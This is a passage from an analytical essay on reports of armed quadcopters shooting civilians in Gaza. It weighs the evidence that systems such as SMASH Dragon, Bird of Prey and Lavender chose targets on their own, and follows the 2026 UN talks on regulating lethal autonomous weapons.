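There is some evidence that Bird of Prey was in Gaza. Anthony Aguilar, the former aid-site guard, reported seeing it there, along with Elbit's bomblet-dropping TerminaTHOR. *DUKE Robotics Corp* (2025), a profile by AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against arms companies, states that the Israeli military revealed in 2025 that it was using Bird of Prey in Gaza. The profile describes a video of an Elbit Thor quadcopter fitted with a Barrett sniper rifle. If that account is accurate, the army has nearly confirmed publicly what it would not confirm to NPR. But AFSC does not quote the army, and a video of the weapon would not show whom it had shot.

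The most detailed testimony from people who attacked with small drones concerns a different weapon. In July 2025, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with seven soldiers and officers who had served in Gaza. They described EVO camera drones, made by the Chinese company Autel and costing about $3,000 each, which troops flew manually with joysticks. An army-issued attachment called the "iron ball" holds a hand grenade, which the operator releases by pressing a button. Most Israeli military companies in Gaza were using these drones, and they did not need a strike command centre's approval to do so.

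These drones dropped grenades and did not shoot, so the investigation is not direct evidence about the gunshot wounds. It does show how some soldiers used a drone's camera to choose whom to attack. Several said that commanders set boundaries that were unmarked on the ground, and that troops attacked anyone who crossed them. S., a soldier who coordinated drone attacks in the Rafah area, where his battalion spent nearly 100 days, said that an average of one person a day was killed in its zone. He said that almost all of them were unarmed, though the battalion's reports listed every one as a terrorist. In one case, he said, soldiers dropped a grenade on a boy who had entered the zone and done nothing.

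S. also said his battalion found people suspicious if they walked too fast, which it took as fleeing, or too slowly, which it took as trying to look normal. Bending down could count as "messing with the ground", a phrase that originally referred to militants launching rockets. These rules resemble the crude target profile of an autonomous weapon, but soldiers watching a screen applied them. An attack that looks mechanical or indiscriminate from the ground is therefore not a sign that a machine chose the target.

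The army said it "categorically rejects" the allegation of intentional harm and that its orders prohibit shooting at uninvolved people. Autel said it had never sold drones to anyone in Israel, though soldiers could still get them through donors or dealers.

Soldiers with gun drones probably followed similar rules, since they fought in the same places and saw the same kind of picture. But purpose-built gun drones have aiming software that these converted camera drones did not need, so the comparison cannot show how much a computer contributed to a rifle shot.

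### Soldiers firing with machine help

The Israeli company Smart Shooter unveiled SMASH Dragon in January 2022. Lappin and Binnie (2022) describe it as a mount that holds a rifle under a small drone, with a sight on top of the rifle that sends its view to the operator.

The operator chooses a target in that picture. Computer vision then tracks the target as it or the drone moves, while software aims the gun and calculates when a shot would hit. According to the trade site Defense Update, the fire-control system "takes over and releases the shot when the target is ...". Smart Shooter's *SMASH Dragon* (2024) advertises a range of up to 300 metres against ground targets.

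The company's rifle sight divides the work similarly. Wasserbly (2023) explains that the sight draws a box around a possible target, the soldier selects and locks on to the target with a switch, and the weapon fires only when the sight is aligned for a hit. Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, said in Globes' *Bringing air force precision fire to light weapons* (March 2026) that the shooter still has to pull the trigger "because this is not an autonomous system".

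Smart Shooter lists a "remote trigger unit" for the drone version but does not specify whether, after locking on, the operator must keep pressing it until the gun fires. Between the lock and the shot, a man might drop his weapon or a child might step in front of him. If the operator could not stop the shot, the computer would control more than its timing. A person would still have chosen the target, however, so SMASH Dragon as advertised is a fire-control system and not an autonomous weapon.

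None of these sources reports that SMASH Dragon was used in Gaza. Smart Shooter told NPR that the Israeli military does not use it, and Syed and colleagues mention it only as something an Israeli company has developed. Zomer reports in *Revolutionary Technology Helps IDF Down Enemy Drones* that troops in Gaza used SMASH, another form of the company's technology, to destroy seven attack drones. That report is about soldiers shooting at drones, so it is not evidence that drones shot at people.

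But soldiers could have had automated help without SMASH Dragon. Elbit Systems' *Bird of Prey* (2021) advertises "Auto Target Tracker and Auto Target Recognition", which detect, classify and follow targets in the camera's view. If Aguilar and AFSC are right about the Bird of Prey drone, some soldiers in Gaza probably had gun drones with this kind of software, though nobody has shown whether they switched it on.

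Bird of Prey supports the case for autonomy better than Lanius does, because it carries both the gun and the recognition software. But Elbit says the software helps a gunner, and there is no evidence that Bird of Prey has fired without one.

Automation could also weaken human control by giving one soldier too much to watch. *Teams Of IDF Drones Work Together In Gaza Combat Missions* (Hambling, 2024) reports that software from the company XTEND lets one operator control several drones. An operator with several camera feeds has less time to study each person in them. The article does not show that the software decided when to fire.

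### AI elsewhere in the Israeli army

The best-documented Israeli uses of AI in Gaza involve weapons other than quadcopters. In June 2026, Haaretz reported on internal military documents describing Server in the Sky, a computer mounted on large Hermes drones. According to Kikar HaShabbat's *המסמכים נחשפים* (2026), a Hebrew account of the Haaretz report, the system analyses the drone's sensor data, identifies and classifies targets, and selects who receives the information. If cloud blocks one drone's view or it has to evade anti-aircraft fire, the system hands the tracking to another drone.

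The Canary (2026) quotes Haaretz as writing that the algorithm could pass targets to "the command center, air force pilots or troops on the ground". The algorithm therefore had a large role in finding targets, but the reported documents do not describe it ordering or carrying out an attack.

The army replied that it uses AI only as an aid, not to replace the judgement of professionals and commanders, and that every strike requires an individual human assessment. Elbit and the defence ministry declined to comment. The army did not mention quadcopters, although its statement is broad enough to cover them, and it did not say how careful the human assessment is.

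Accounts of Lavender suggest that human review of targets can be very brief. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) cites six Israeli intelligence officers who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, mainly for air strikes on their homes. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that it was a man. The army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, but noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims. If the sources are right, a human formally approved each strike but did little to check the system's choice.

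No evidence connects either system to the quadcopter shootings. A link to Server in the Sky is conceivable, because it can send targets to ground troops, who fly quadcopters. A soldier could have launched one at a person the software had flagged, but nobody has documented such a case.

Lavender fits the accounts of quadcopter attacks less well. It picked out individuals, whom the army then tried to bomb at home, while most of the accounts describe fire at people in streets, tents and aid queues. The soldiers who spoke to +972 Magazine said they attacked people because of where they were or how they moved, and a unit does not need a list of names to attack everyone beyond a certain line.

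### What would settle the question

If investigators recovered a gun drone, they could identify the model and examine its software to see whether it could fire without an operator's command. They would still not know which mode it was in during a particular shooting.

Control logs could show whether a person chose the target and fired, if they recorded when the operator locked on to a target, when the operator gave the command to fire and when the gun went off. A shot fired without a person choosing the target or giving the command would be strong evidence of autonomy. The army is most likely to hold any such logs, as well as the unit orders that would show who could authorise fire, at whom, and whether soldiers could use automatic tracking.

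Screen recordings might help even without the army's cooperation. +972 Magazine used the layout of a controller screen, which displayed the words "Iron ball drop device", as part of its evidence that one grenade drone was probably an Autel. The original of the Kfir Brigade soldier's video might show a manual crosshair or a box that automatically followed the two children.

Testimony may be the easiest of these to obtain, since Israeli soldiers have already spoken to reporters about grenade-dropping quadcopters and, in Haaretz and Der Spiegel, apparently about larger aircraft. A detailed account from someone who operated a drone with a rifle is still missing. Such an operator could say whether the software marked people on the screen, who chose among them, and whether the gun fired when the operator pressed the trigger or waited for the computer.

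## What the reports have been used to argue about autonomous weapons

The websites Inkstick and Zeteo both used the quadcopter reports in the wider debate about AI and war. Inkstick made the stronger claim, describing sniper drones in Gaza as "an all too real example of the ethical consequences of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" in the subheading of an article by Bree Megivern.

The article offers no direct evidence that the drones chose their own targets. Megivern describes a rifle barrel "capable of being fired remotely", and the one product discussed in detail, SMASH Dragon, needs a person to pull the trigger. The link to autonomy rests instead on the Israeli army's experiments with AI in targeting decisions and on how little outsiders know about the drones' targeting. These are good reasons to ask whether a person or the drone decides to fire, but they don't settle the question.

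Megivern's recommendations fit the evidence better than the subheading does. Megivern recommends first putting pressure on Israel to obey existing law, and allows that governments "can take time" to weigh restrictions on autonomous weapons. In the longer term, Megivern suggests a legal minimum of "meaningful human control", under which people would decide whom to target and how much force to use, as a soldier already does when picking out a person on a screen and shooting.

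In Zeteo, Spencer Ackerman wrote that Gaza gave a glimpse of wars fought "at the scale of AI-generated target selection" and, with the armed quadcopter, "with terrifying intimacy". The AI he meant was Lavender, and he did not claim that a quadcopter had selected a target.

Ackerman's main concern was that the weapon would spread. Zeteo reported that Turkey and the US Army had each shown a gun-carrying quadcopter at least five years earlier, and Ackerman expected militias to follow because the modification is cheap. In his April 2024 address as the new rector of the University of Glasgow, the surgeon Ghassan Abu Sitta similarly predicted that such drones would be used in Mumbai, Nairobi and São Paulo. A ban on autonomous weapons would do little to prevent this, since a militia can use a gun drone with a person at the controls.

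### Claims about Israeli military AI in general

Some campaigners for a treaty also cite Gaza, but in connection with other systems. An August 2026 briefing by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) links to +972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender. In March, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) said in a statement that people in Iran and Gaza were "already paying the price of AI-enabled digital dehumanisation". That phrase refers to military AI in general, so it is not evidence about quadcopters.

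A Reuters report carried by ThePrint the same month listed Gaza among the conflicts where armies had used "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons". This comes closer, but the term could include almost any drone with tracking software. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns more generally that inaction would leave civilians exposed to fast-moving military technology, an argument that does not depend on what happened in Gaza.

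### Which drones the UN text would cover

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The treaty's expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report defines lethal autonomous weapons and sets out elements that a future agreement could contain, but it is not a treaty and bans nothing by itself.

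An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined these weapons as ones that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group kept changing the wording until its last day. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then said he understood the new version to be about what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for.

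He also said that if the people carrying out an attack have themselves determined the target, or a particular group of targets, that counts towards excluding the weapon from the definition. He would still include the weapon if they gave it only a category of targets and the system selected what to attack within that category.

A remotely piloted gun drone falls outside the definition because the soldier does all three tasks, so the text would neither prohibit nor regulate it. That could change if the same drone also had an autonomous mode. On the chair's reading, the capability alone would seem to bring the drone inside the definition, even if a soldier fired every shot manually.

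A drone with assisted aiming is harder to classify. According to SMASH Dragon's maker, the operator chooses the target and the computer times the shot. Some wording considered during the drafting would have excluded a weapon only if personnel had determined both the target and the "moment of engagement", so a drone whose computer times the shot might not have qualified. In a separate United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that the essential question was "who determines the target to be engaged". The drone would still have to be able to select a target to meet the basic definition, so a system that only follows the operator's choice probably falls outside it.

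Elbit's Bird of Prey is harder to classify. It would count as an autonomous weapon if its target-recognition software could select a person and fire without the gunner, but Elbit advertises that software only as an aid.

An earlier draft, from July 2024, also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", as quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, supported that wording because it closed a loophole. The wording might have covered a drone whose operator merely approves whatever the software proposes. It was no longer in the December 2025 draft.

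| Type of gun drone | Within the UN definition? | What the UN text would do | What the ICRC's proposed ban would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode | Nothing | Nothing |
| Assisted aiming, with the operator choosing the target | Probably not | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Selects people and fires by itself | Yes | Regulate it, and prohibit it if it cannot comply with the law | Prohibit it |

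The last row matters most for the strongest versions of the allegations, in which the drones chose their own victims. Even if these were true, the drafts would not have banned the drones as a type. The December draft prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and the use of autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is illegal with any weapon. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful under conditions such as limits on the area and duration of an operation and a way to switch the weapon off in time.

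The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered this a serious gap. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded and surrendering fighters. In den Bosch did not mention this ban when he presented the adopted report the following week.

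In den Bosch also cut a paragraph during the final drafting. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said he did so because states could not agree how binding its language should be. Austria regretted the cut and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under the corresponding passage in the December draft, states were not to make or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

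### Whether the shootings show that a treaty is urgent

The strongest argument for citing Gaza is about future weapons. A company already sells a drone that combines a gun with target-recognition software. The soldiers who spoke to +972 Magazine described rules simple enough for a machine to follow, such as attacking anyone who crosses a line. A machine applying that rule would never hesitate or refuse, and an army could run it in many places at once. If governments wait for a proven autonomous shooting before they act, the weapons may already be common.

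The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC made a similar argument in a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, urging states to act before autonomous weapons "proliferated beyond control". The ICRC adds that armies and armed groups could modify or misuse such weapons, and that police forces might acquire them.

The shootings are a poor example of what autonomous weapons do. The available evidence suggests that soldiers saw people on a screen and decided to shoot them. If so, the army already met the demand that a person make the decision to fire, and civilians died anyway. Describing these deaths as the work of a machine also lets the army truthfully reply that a soldier was in control, without explaining why the soldier fired.

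Supporters of a treaty can respond that human control should mean more than having a person fire the weapon. The December draft called for trained operators, a responsible chain of command and a human assessment of the legal obligations. The ICRC praised a later provision requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable and traceable. Traceability would be useful in Gaza, where nobody outside the army can say who or what fired a given shot. However, these duties would apply only to weapons that meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, and a gun drone that a soldier flies using its camera does not.

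A treaty on autonomous weapons could help prevent a more automated version of what witnesses describe, but it would not have made the reported shootings any more illegal. The principle of distinction already requires soldiers to tell civilians from fighters and to attack only fighters, whatever weapon they use.

### Enforcing the law that already exists

Syed and colleagues start from that principle in their Costs of War study. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out detailed duties to take precautions in attack, but it says it respects customary law, which contains many of the same rules. In the researchers' view, the units flying small drones appear to lack safeguards that are standard in other countries' drone operations, including command oversight, analysis before a strike and reliable identification of the target.

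They recommend that armies introduce digital audit trails and central legal vetting for attacks by small drones, and formal training in the use of lethal force. They also want clear rules on who may authorise an attack, so that courts and military authorities can hold both the operator and the commander responsible. Where footage, forensic evidence or survivors' testimony points to harm to civilians, they call for independent investigations and, where appropriate, prosecutions.

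These proposals fit the Gaza evidence more closely than a ban on autonomy does, because they apply whether a soldier aims by hand or with a computer's help. An audit trail would make it harder for a commander to blame an unnamed operator or a software fault.

Enforcement would be difficult because the Israeli army itself would hold the audit trails. Megivern doubts that pressure on Israel will work easily, given the United States' support for it. A soldier told +972 Magazine that his battalion recorded unarmed victims as terrorists, and an army that does this could enter the same false claim in a digital record. Independent access to the original video is especially important because video would be harder to explain away.

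Syed and colleagues also go beyond existing law. They call for licensing, limits on use and safeguards against the spread of small armed drones, and for the United States and other countries to stop transferring tactical drone technology to Israel. Governments could halt transfers without Israel's consent, though the effect might be limited because Israeli companies make gun drones. Licensing and limits on use would address Ackerman's fear of imitation more directly than a treaty on autonomy, because they would also cover remotely piloted drones.

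### The treaty talks in late 2026

Many countries supported the September report, though often reluctantly. AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that 128 countries had agreed to it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text did not reflect all the progress states had made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria agreed and asked for a mandate to negotiate at the CCW's review conference in November.

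Russia wanted the discussions to continue without new rules. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records its delegate telling a preparatory meeting that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States had already resisted the term "human control" in March and, according to WILPF, proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That standard would be weak protection against the conduct soldiers in Gaza have described, because an operator could sincerely believe that anyone beyond an unmarked line was a threat.

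Israel has also opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Its delegates have argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and that such weapons could spare civilians by striking more precisely. But a more accurate weapon protects civilians only if the people who set its targets intend to protect them.

At the review conference, a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

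Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on 21 November the proposal still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding.

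Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could start in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 it passed a resolution that put autonomous weapons on its agenda for the next year, and in December 2025 more than 150 states voted for another, which Russia and the United States opposed. These resolutions are not binding. States could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, but it would bind only those that joined, and Israel could stay out.
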